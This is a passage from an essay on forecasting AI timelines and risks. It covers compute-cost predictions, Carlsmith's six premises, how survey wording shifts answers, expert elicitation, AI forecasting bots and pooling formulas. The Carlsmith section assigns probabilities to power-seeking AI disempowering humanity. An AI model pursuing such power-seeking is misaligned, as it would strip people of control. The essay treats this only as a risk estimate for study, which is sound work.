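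The spending forecasts were soon out of date. The median superforecaster had expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the compute cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December. Some tournament teams had reasoned that training costs were stuck at around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting back, or that developers were running out of text.

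The efficiency forecasts are harder to check, because the tournament asked about image recognition and the teams noticed that hardly anyone updated the reference data. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Even halving every 14 months is a gain of 1.8 times a year, which is above both groups' ranges.

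Better inputs would therefore push the model's answer up towards Epoch's 76% and further widen its gap with the direct answers. This doesn't show that 3.75% is wrong, since accurate inputs don't help if the model is bad. But anyone can replace a bad input in the model, which they can't do with the 3.75% because it was given without inputs.

### Putting weights on rival models

An analyst who doesn't trust any single model can use several and state how much weight she gives each. Ajeya Cotra did this in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like the Direct Approach, the report estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute, but it bases the amount needed on biology. Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the computation a brain does while growing up, 10% to all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, and 10% to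 an estimate based on the size of the human genome. She divided 65% among three versions of an artificial network about as powerful as a brain (20%, 30% and 15%, depending on how long each piece of training feedback takes), and reserved 10% in case none of these was right. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

Anyone who thinks evolution is irrelevant can move its 10% elsewhere and see how the date changes. But Cotra had no formula for the 30% or the 10%, which are also overall judgements, though about smaller questions. Different people have also reached very different dates with this method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain and in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he changed this to 2040. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022.

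In 2023 Epoch rated other people's forecasts. Its team found Cotra's report the most convincing model of how AI develops. It preferred Tom Davidson's model among those that rely on the history of other technologies, and a forecast by the forecasting group Samotsvety, with a median of 2043, among those based on judgement. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the review combined the credence that team members gave each forecast, and treated the models as a starting point for a view and the judgemental forecasts as finished views. That seems right, because a good judgemental forecaster has presumably already read Cotra's report, so averaging the two would count the report twice.

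Forecasters don't always agree with their own models' results. Epoch's staff said that the Direct Approach's default inputs did not represent their overall view. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published both model results and overall judgements in the timelines forecast behind its scenario *AI 2027*. It forecast when AI would match the best human programmers while working faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median was 2027 in a model that extended METR's time horizons, 2028 in a model that added up the remaining gaps in ability, and 2030 overall. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2027 in both models and 2028 overall. Both chose later overall dates to account for delays that the models left out.

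The physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models in June 2025. One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together take

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at one minute or one day. It would have been very hard to find this problem in an overall judgement. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these models with a new one, which at first gave dates several years later for the full automation of coding. Lifland's overall judgement had already allowed for part of that.

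### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and gave each a probability. The forecasting company Good Judgment then had superforecasters give their own probabilities for the premises. They answered alone at first, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and gave their final answers in May 2023.

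| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that plans and acts is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe versions cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
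| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%, so the superforecasters' lower overall estimate comes entirely from those premises. The sixth premise is partly a moral question, so skill at forecasting may not help much with it. The overall answers alone would show only that the superforecasters were less worried. With the separate answers, someone who wanted to change their minds would know not to focus on how hard it is to build safe AI.

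The superforecasters' overall answer was five times the product of their median answers to the separate premises. They may not have believed what their separate answers implied, but the gap could also come from the way medians work. Suppose three people assign two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is only 4%. An analyst can avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

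Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a more direct pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference from 1%, but nobody can say how much.

### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

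Critics say forecasts like Carlsmith's are almost bound to come out too low. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the argument, made this objection and used only three steps for his own estimate, which came to at least 77%. Forecasters may estimate too low because they forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have already happened, hesitate to give a step 95% even when that is justified, or leave out other routes to the same result.

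Suppose that AI will do most AI research by some date only if five things happen: compute keeps growing, training data don't run out, systems learn to work for weeks unsupervised, they learn which experiments are worth running, and companies trust them. There is a 50% chance that current methods are good enough, in which case each step has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has a 35% chance. Every step then has a 65% chance when considered alone. But once a few have happened, it is much more likely that current methods are good enough, so the remaining steps become more likely too:

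| Step | Considered alone | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 65% | 65% |
| Data don't run out | 65% | 79% |
| Systems work unsupervised | 65% | 88% |
| Systems choose good experiments | 65% | 92% |
| Companies trust them | 65% | 94% |
| All five | 12% | 39% |

A forecaster who multiplies the first column gets less than a third of the right answer. Even one who understands the problem, but is unwilling to go above 80% for any step, ends up at 26%.

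One reply is that the error comes from the inputs, since the second column uses the same multiplication as the first and gets the right answer. Forecasters therefore need better conditional probabilities, and perhaps fewer steps. Another reply is that overall judgements of such chains are often too *high*. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. An overall judgement may therefore be higher than the product only because of this mistake.

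It also matters which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's argument thought the steps should describe how humanity reaches safety, because safety also needs many things to go right. Five such steps at 90% each would leave a 41% chance of failure. An analyst can ask for a stepwise estimate of each outcome and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If breaking an outcome into steps biases its probability downward, the total should be below 100%.

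### What experiments have found

The best evidence for breaking up a question comes from estimates of quantities. Suppose someone's overall guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, but she can break the question into three parts and her estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 27, which is still an improvement. The tournament's forecasts of spending and efficiency were both too low, so their errors seem to have compounded rather than cancelled.

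MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental decomposition*, tested when breaking a question into parts improves estimates. In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems where the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. Their own experiments, with 280 people and 10 problems, showed the same pattern, and on the easier problems the decomposed estimates were often worse than overall ones. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends decomposition when uncertainty is high and an overall estimate when it isn't. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers and found no clear benefit from decomposition.

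The arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain enough to qualify, and people probably know more about training budgets than about the date. But these experiments mostly used facts that the researchers could look up, and everyone knew how the parts fitted together. Multiplying the number of smokers by the number of cigarettes each one smokes gives the total number of cigarettes smoked, but nobody knows whether the Direct Approach's parts combine into a date for transformative AI.

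### What AI forecasters add

AI forecasting agents have recently provided a different kind of evidence. An agent is usually a language model and a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The agent from the company Cassi writes sub-questions and search queries, filters what it finds, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

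AI forecasting agents are now close to the best humans on general questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, though on questions whose answers were already known. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several agents on new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the humans and the newer agents answered entirely different questions.

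The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by giving its professional forecasters and the bots the same new questions. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, far too small a gap to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

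Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that he has come to think tacit judgement matters less than he once believed. His reason is that language models now forecast about as well as people, even though they lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. He argues that people use tacit judgement because proper analysis would take them too long, whereas an AI can look up a base rate (how often similar things have happened) for almost every part of a question.

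If de Neufville is right, bots that calculate base rates should forecast more accurately. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of 48 bots that competed in spring 2026, using explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.02 with accuracy, compared with 0.24 for researching sub-questions and 0.34 for checking similar questions or markets. None of these correlations was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. With about 40 bots, the survey could easily miss a real effect, and the correlation for base rates had been 0.38 among the previous season's prize winners. The survey is weak evidence against de Neufville's view, but the bots' overall success is not enough to support it.

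The agents also don't state their weights in the way his argument implies. In a short prompt, Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for yes and no. It also instructs them to put extra weight on the status quo, without specifying how much, and then to give a probability. No formula turns the notes into that probability. The research is explicit, but the language model makes an overall judgement at the end, and readers can't see how much weight it gave each piece of evidence.

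Some agents may be borrowing human judgement as well. Good Judgment points out that when GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices on ForecastBench, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Those prices reflect any knowledge the bettors had but couldn't explain. In a Financial Times test on American interest rates, an AI system did no better than the market, and according to its own explanation, one of its forecasts relied heavily on market trackers. Borrowing from markets can't account for every success, since some AI companies make money by betting against market prices, but it makes the agents a poor test of forecasting without tacit judgement.

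Questions about AI itself have been harder for everyone. Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, possibly because starting from a base rate works badly in this field. The misses may also amount to one big mistake rather than many separate ones, because AI abilities tend to rise together. The AIs that FRI tested about a year earlier were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, which is a problem for any forecast built from steps like Carlsmith's. FRI's researchers told Alexander that a forecasting AI told to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what would follow.

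## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

Breaking a question into parts can change a forecast a lot, and so can much smaller changes in wording. The best data on this come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. It asked randomly chosen groups nearly the same question in different ways, and some of the answers were decades apart.

### Who answers the surveys?

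In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the first three rounds, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) gives the main results of the fourth:

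| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| People in the results | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines could do all occupations by | about 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies, and then dropped the people it had invited by mistake. This could bias the results if people with strong views about AI are more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else.

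People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The 2024 sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. These gaps could shift the dates in the table, but they can't explain why different wordings get different answers, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random.

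### A year or a probability?

AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities and asks for years: how long until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? It gives the other half three periods and asks for probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? Each person gets the same format throughout the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023 and found these medians:

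| Asked for years | Median | Asked for a probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) said 20, while people asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years said 30%.

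The way the answers are averaged doesn't explain the difference. If half of the researchers reach a 50% chance within 20 years, then half of them must think HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years, so the median probability should be about 50%. Chance is also a poor explanation, since 1,714 people answered and AI Impacts split them at random. Many researchers would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions.

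Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2040 (17 years away) for people who gave years and in 2057 (34 years away) for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

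The way of asking changes forecasts about a job as familiar as retail sales, as well as about a vague idea like HLMI. When AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

The numbers in the question may themselves affect the answer. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take that as the sensible range and spread her probabilities across it. Asking when the chance will reach 90% also assumes that it eventually will, which a sceptic may not believe. AI Impacts could test the first idea by offering different years to different people.

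### All tasks or all occupations?

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. It defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet in the 2024 round, the date for a 50% chance was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, and the gap was larger in every earlier round.

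Nobody knows why the answers differ, but the questions differ in other ways too. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who get the occupation question first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines will be among the last to take over. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, which are similar to their own. Going through examples may remind them of obstacles that the words "every task" don't.

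Some of them may also think that an occupation counts only once employers have replaced people, although both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their review of AGI forecasts, which describes the date for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

Adamczewski found that the date for tasks gets far more publicity than the date for occupations. He prefers to combine them, which gives a 50% date of 2073 for the 2023 results. This at least stops people from quoting whichever date they like. But if the two questions mean the same thing, the two answers can't both be right, and 2073 is a compromise between them.

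The survey's questions about extinction have a similar problem. In 2023, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median chance that humans would fail to control AI and that this would cause the same outcome was 10%. Different people answered the two versions, and most people give round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The two medians are still inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways the outcome could happen.

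### Is there a settled belief to elicit?

The researchers may have no date in mind and make one up when asked. The change from 2022 to 2023 gives some support to this, as the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift suggests that the forecast for *every* task doesn't depend much on what people expect of particular ones.

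*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an even larger effect from a 2023 FRI survey. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X". It is hard to say that either number is what people believed before the survey. AI researchers are probably more comfortable with probabilities than most people, but AI Impacts discusses the worry that some of its own respondents may say 5% when they mean something far smaller.

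I think the claim that there is no belief goes too far, though. The dates for HLMI moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the format can't explain that change. Even the people who gave probabilities, which leads to later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined the year before. More plausibly, a typical researcher believes something loose, for instance that HLMI is more than a few years but less than a century away, and the question influences which point in that range she gives.

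If so, an analyst can learn more from how forecasts change when the question's wording stays the same than from the dates themselves. If one group of experts says 2040 and another says 2057, they may really disagree, or one group may have answered with years and the other with probabilities.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Even when everyone understands the question, the people reporting the answers can change what the answers mean. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up to survey experts and superforecasters regularly. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In November 2025, FRI's *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average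 expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

FRI had instead asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the actual level of progress. So the 23% was a meta-prediction, an expert's prediction of what other experts will answer.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. One panelist might be certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", so she would answer 23% while giving "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. Another might think there is a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody does. Her expected share is also 0.46 × 50% = 23%. If the expected share is 23%, the probability that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" can be anything from 0% to 46%.

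After the complaint, FRI corrected the report and the post. Both now accurately state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had a sensible reason to ask about votes. By 2030 AI may have cured a cancer without writing a decent novel, and somebody has to decide which scenario that matches. But FRI could have used a vote to settle the question and still asked for a probability, namely how likely it is that *most* panelists will choose "rapid". In the spring of 2026 it asked a similar question about AGI, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

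The correction doesn't address the post's other complaint, that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. A panelist who expects less progress than that can only choose "slow", so readers will count her as expecting the slow scenario.

### Giving experts a second chance

Researchers have designed several procedures to catch misunderstandings before they affect the results. One is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*.

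Suppose an analyst asks five researchers how many of a benchmark's 200 problems the best AI system will solve a year from now. In the "investigate" stage, each researcher makes sure she understands the question, looks up whatever she likes, and answers alone in four steps. One of them might answer like this:

1. The lowest plausible number is 90.
2. The highest plausible number is 170.
3. Her best guess is 140.
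4. She is 60% confident that the true number will be between 90 and 170.

The researchers will have different levels of confidence, so the analyst stretches or shrinks each interval to the same level, often 80%:

lower = 140 − (140 − 90) × 80/60 = 73
upper = 140 + (170 − 140) × 80/60 = 180

This is rough, because an interval a third wider is not necessarily a third more likely to contain the answer. With slightly different numbers, the upper end could have been more than 200, which is impossible.

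IDEA starts with the extremes because people who start with a best guess tend to add only a little on each side. It also lets experts choose their own confidence level, because people who have to give an 80% interval usually make it far too narrow. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four steps on epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies that used other formats.

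In the "discuss" stage, the researchers see everyone's answers without names and talk about their reasons. One might point out that 20 of the problems have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect system would get only 180. They don't have to agree. In the "estimate" stage, each researcher answers again in private, and this one changes her answers to 90, 155, 130 and 70%. Her 80% interval now runs from 84 to 159. In the "aggregate" stage, the analyst combines the five researchers' second answers with a formula, usually an average.

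IDEA borrows much from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Delphi experts usually don't meet. They fill in a questionnaire, receive a summary of everyone's answers and often their reasons, and then fill in the questionnaire again, sometimes for several rounds. In an early study by Dalkey and Helmer, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000.

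In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts meet with a facilitator. Each expert first writes down their own range, median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows everyone the curves. After a discussion, the group agrees on one curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The facilitator also tells them what that curve implies, so that they can object.

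That last step would have been useful in the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents never saw the curves that researchers fitted to their answers. Adamczewski gives the example of someone who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, when the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. A facilitator could also ask someone who puts the 50% point at 20 years whether she really believes there are even odds of HLMI by then. Whether or not she changed the year, her answers would be consistent, and the analyst would know that she had thought about it.

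A discussion would probably also have cleared up the confusion between feasibility and adoption. But these procedures take hours for a handful of questions, and putting 2,778 researchers through them would be very expensive.

### Does discussion make forecasts more accurate?

Experts nearly always agree more after a discussion, which can look like improvement even when it isn't. The five researchers who gave a benchmark a 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% chance of being solved within a year have an average Brier score of 0.0725 if a system solves it. If they discuss it and all settle on 75%, their average score falls to 0.0625, even though their pooled forecast was already 75%. The score would also have fallen by 0.01 if no system had solved the benchmark. So a study has to compare the pooled forecasts before and after the discussion, not only the individual ones.

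Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining judgements. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the pooled answers of people who had no contact with each other; they were less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results are only moderately encouraging for using Delphi with experts who forecast AI.

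Other experiments show how discussion can fail. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let some see other people's answers. Those students became more confident and their answers moved closer together, but the group's average didn't become more accurate. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) found that people in Delphi-like groups mostly changed their minds in the direction of the majority, which helps if the majority is right.

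But the students in the Swiss experiment saw only numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) had people discuss questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in groups of five and agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to work alone or in teams, and the teams did better. In an IDEA study of 76 people who forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, discussion also improved the pooled estimates, partly because it removed ambiguities in the questions.

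Talking probably helps when people share facts and arguments that the others lack, such as the 20 wrong answer keys. In AI, some of the most useful facts are secret. A researcher who has seen an unreleased result but can't mention it can contribute only her forecast, and the others can't tell whether she knows something or is just optimistic. Anonymity makes this worse, because they don't know where she works.

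### Using these procedures for AI risk

Researchers have started to use IDEA and Delphi to estimate the risks of AI, for which there are few data. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI systems, and asked them for probabilities for use in a risk model. The experts had to judge what a system's performance on these tests would mean for a real attack.

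Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) extended this to nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They broke each attack into steps and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. They then drew values at random from these estimates many times to get a range for the total risk. They needed experts because hardly anyone has data on these quantities.

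The MIT AI Risk Initiative used Delphi with a much larger group. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts gave AI a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These are very different events, and an expert could reach 10% by considering only the financial losses. If governments or companies do add safeguards, nobody will be able to check the estimate.

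### Can language models replace the experts?

Nine attack models, each with several steps and several levels of AI ability, require more estimates than experts have time to give. Barrett and colleagues therefore also used simulated experts, which are language models that give estimates in the role of specialists. An analyst can ask a simulated expert hundreds of questions at almost no cost, but it is hard to find out whether its answers are good.

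One can compare them with human experts' answers, but close agreement has two explanations. The model may have reasoned its way to a similar view, or it may have read what the experts wrote. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment, word for word:

| | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 241 language models (2026) |
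|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgements. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and they may have relied on such sources in other answers without mentioning it. An analyst who replaced the researchers with the models would get a roughly similar number but lose nearly all the disagreement. She might report that the risk is almost certainly between 3% and 16%, when many people who know the field would put it outside that range.

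Adding more models wouldn't help much, and newer ones agree even more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. Estimates also rose with the model's price, from a typical 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. More capable models tend to cost more, so the expensive ones may estimate the risk more accurately, but the data don't show that they do.

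Kauk used only one wording, so the study can't show whether the question's format affects language models' answers as it does people's. An analyst could easily test this by asking each model for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI and, in a separate conversation, for the probability of HLMI by that year. An answer of 30% to the second question would show that the model was inconsistent, but a consistent answer of 50% wouldn't show that its forecast was right.

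The better test is to score simulated experts on questions that will soon have answers, as Metaculus does with its forecasting bots. But the questions in a risk model are mostly conditional, such as how often an attack would succeed if the attackers had a system that could solve a given Cybench problem. The AIs in FRI's tests had more trouble with conditional questions, so a good record on ordinary ones wouldn't be enough to show that simulated experts are reliable in a risk model.

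## What can a formula do with the forecasts alone?

Suppose three AI researchers give chances of 10%, 20% and 60% that some system will solve a benchmark within a year. Four common formulas combine these into single forecasts of 30%, 20%, 26% and 11%. The right choice of formula depends mainly on how much the researchers' evidence overlaps, which the analyst can't work out from the forecasts alone.

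### Four formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The w's are the pool weights, which sum to one. With equal weights, the three forecasts give (10 + 20 + 60) / 3 = 30%. (Whether better forecasters should get more weight is a separate question.)

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the results for all outcomes sum to one. On a yes/no question, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are p / (1 − p):

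odds = (1/9 × 1/4 × 3/2)^(1/3) = 0.347
p = 0.347 / 1.347 = 26%

The median is the middle forecast, here 20%.

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from 50% to allow for information that the experts don't share. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Squaring the odds from the logarithmic pool gives odds of 0.347² = 0.12, or a probability of 11%. An analyst can extremize any pool this way. Raising the odds of the plain mean to the power 2.5 also happens to give 11%.

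The formulas differ most when somebody gives a very low or very high probability. Here the most sceptical researcher lowers her forecast from 10% to 0.1% and then to zero, while the other two stay at 20% and 60%:

| | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| The same, squared | 11% | 0.5% | 0% |

Suppose one forecaster's probability is already far below the others', and she makes it a hundred times smaller. The mean hardly moves, and the median doesn't move at all, so if she knows something decisive, both lose that information. The geometric mean of odds reflects the change, but it also lets a single forecast of 0% bring the pooled forecast to 0%, even if everyone else thinks the event is likely.

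The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with a case that favours the mean. One expert says 10% and another says 1%. If the analyst thinks that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is 5.5%, which is the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which makes more sense if both experts are partly right and each has some of the evidence.

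### What each formula preserves

Suppose all three researchers see news that they consider twice as likely if a system is going to solve the benchmark than if none is. Each doubles her odds, so the forecasts become 18%, 33% and 75%, with a mean of 42%. If the analyst instead averages the original forecasts to get 30% and then doubles the odds, she gets 46%. The linear pool's answer therefore depends on whether she pools before or after the news, while the geometric mean of odds gives 41% either way. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and it is one of the main theoretical arguments for the logarithmic pool.

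The logarithmic pool has a different inconsistency when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two experts forecast which company will solve the benchmark first:

| | Company X | Company Y | Nobody | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Second expert | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% | 44% |

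Both experts see a 50% chance that somebody solves it, but the logarithmic pool lowers this to 44% because they disagree about who. If the analyst had asked only whether anyone would solve it, the same formula would have given 50%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) states that, for three or more outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that avoids this problem and also leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged.

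Extreme answers have little effect on the median, which is useful when some respondents have misread the question or made a typing error. However, the medians for a full set of possible outcomes may not sum to 100%. If three experts each give 60% to a different one of three outcomes and 20% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 20%, and the total is only 60%.

No formula has all of these properties, and researchers haven't agreed on which properties matter most. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues reviewed the statistical literature in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) and found no consensus on the best method. They also found that different fields had worked on the same formulas in parallel under different names.

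### Why averaging helps

For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging is simple arithmetic. If p̄ is the mean forecast and x is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, then

(p̄ − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

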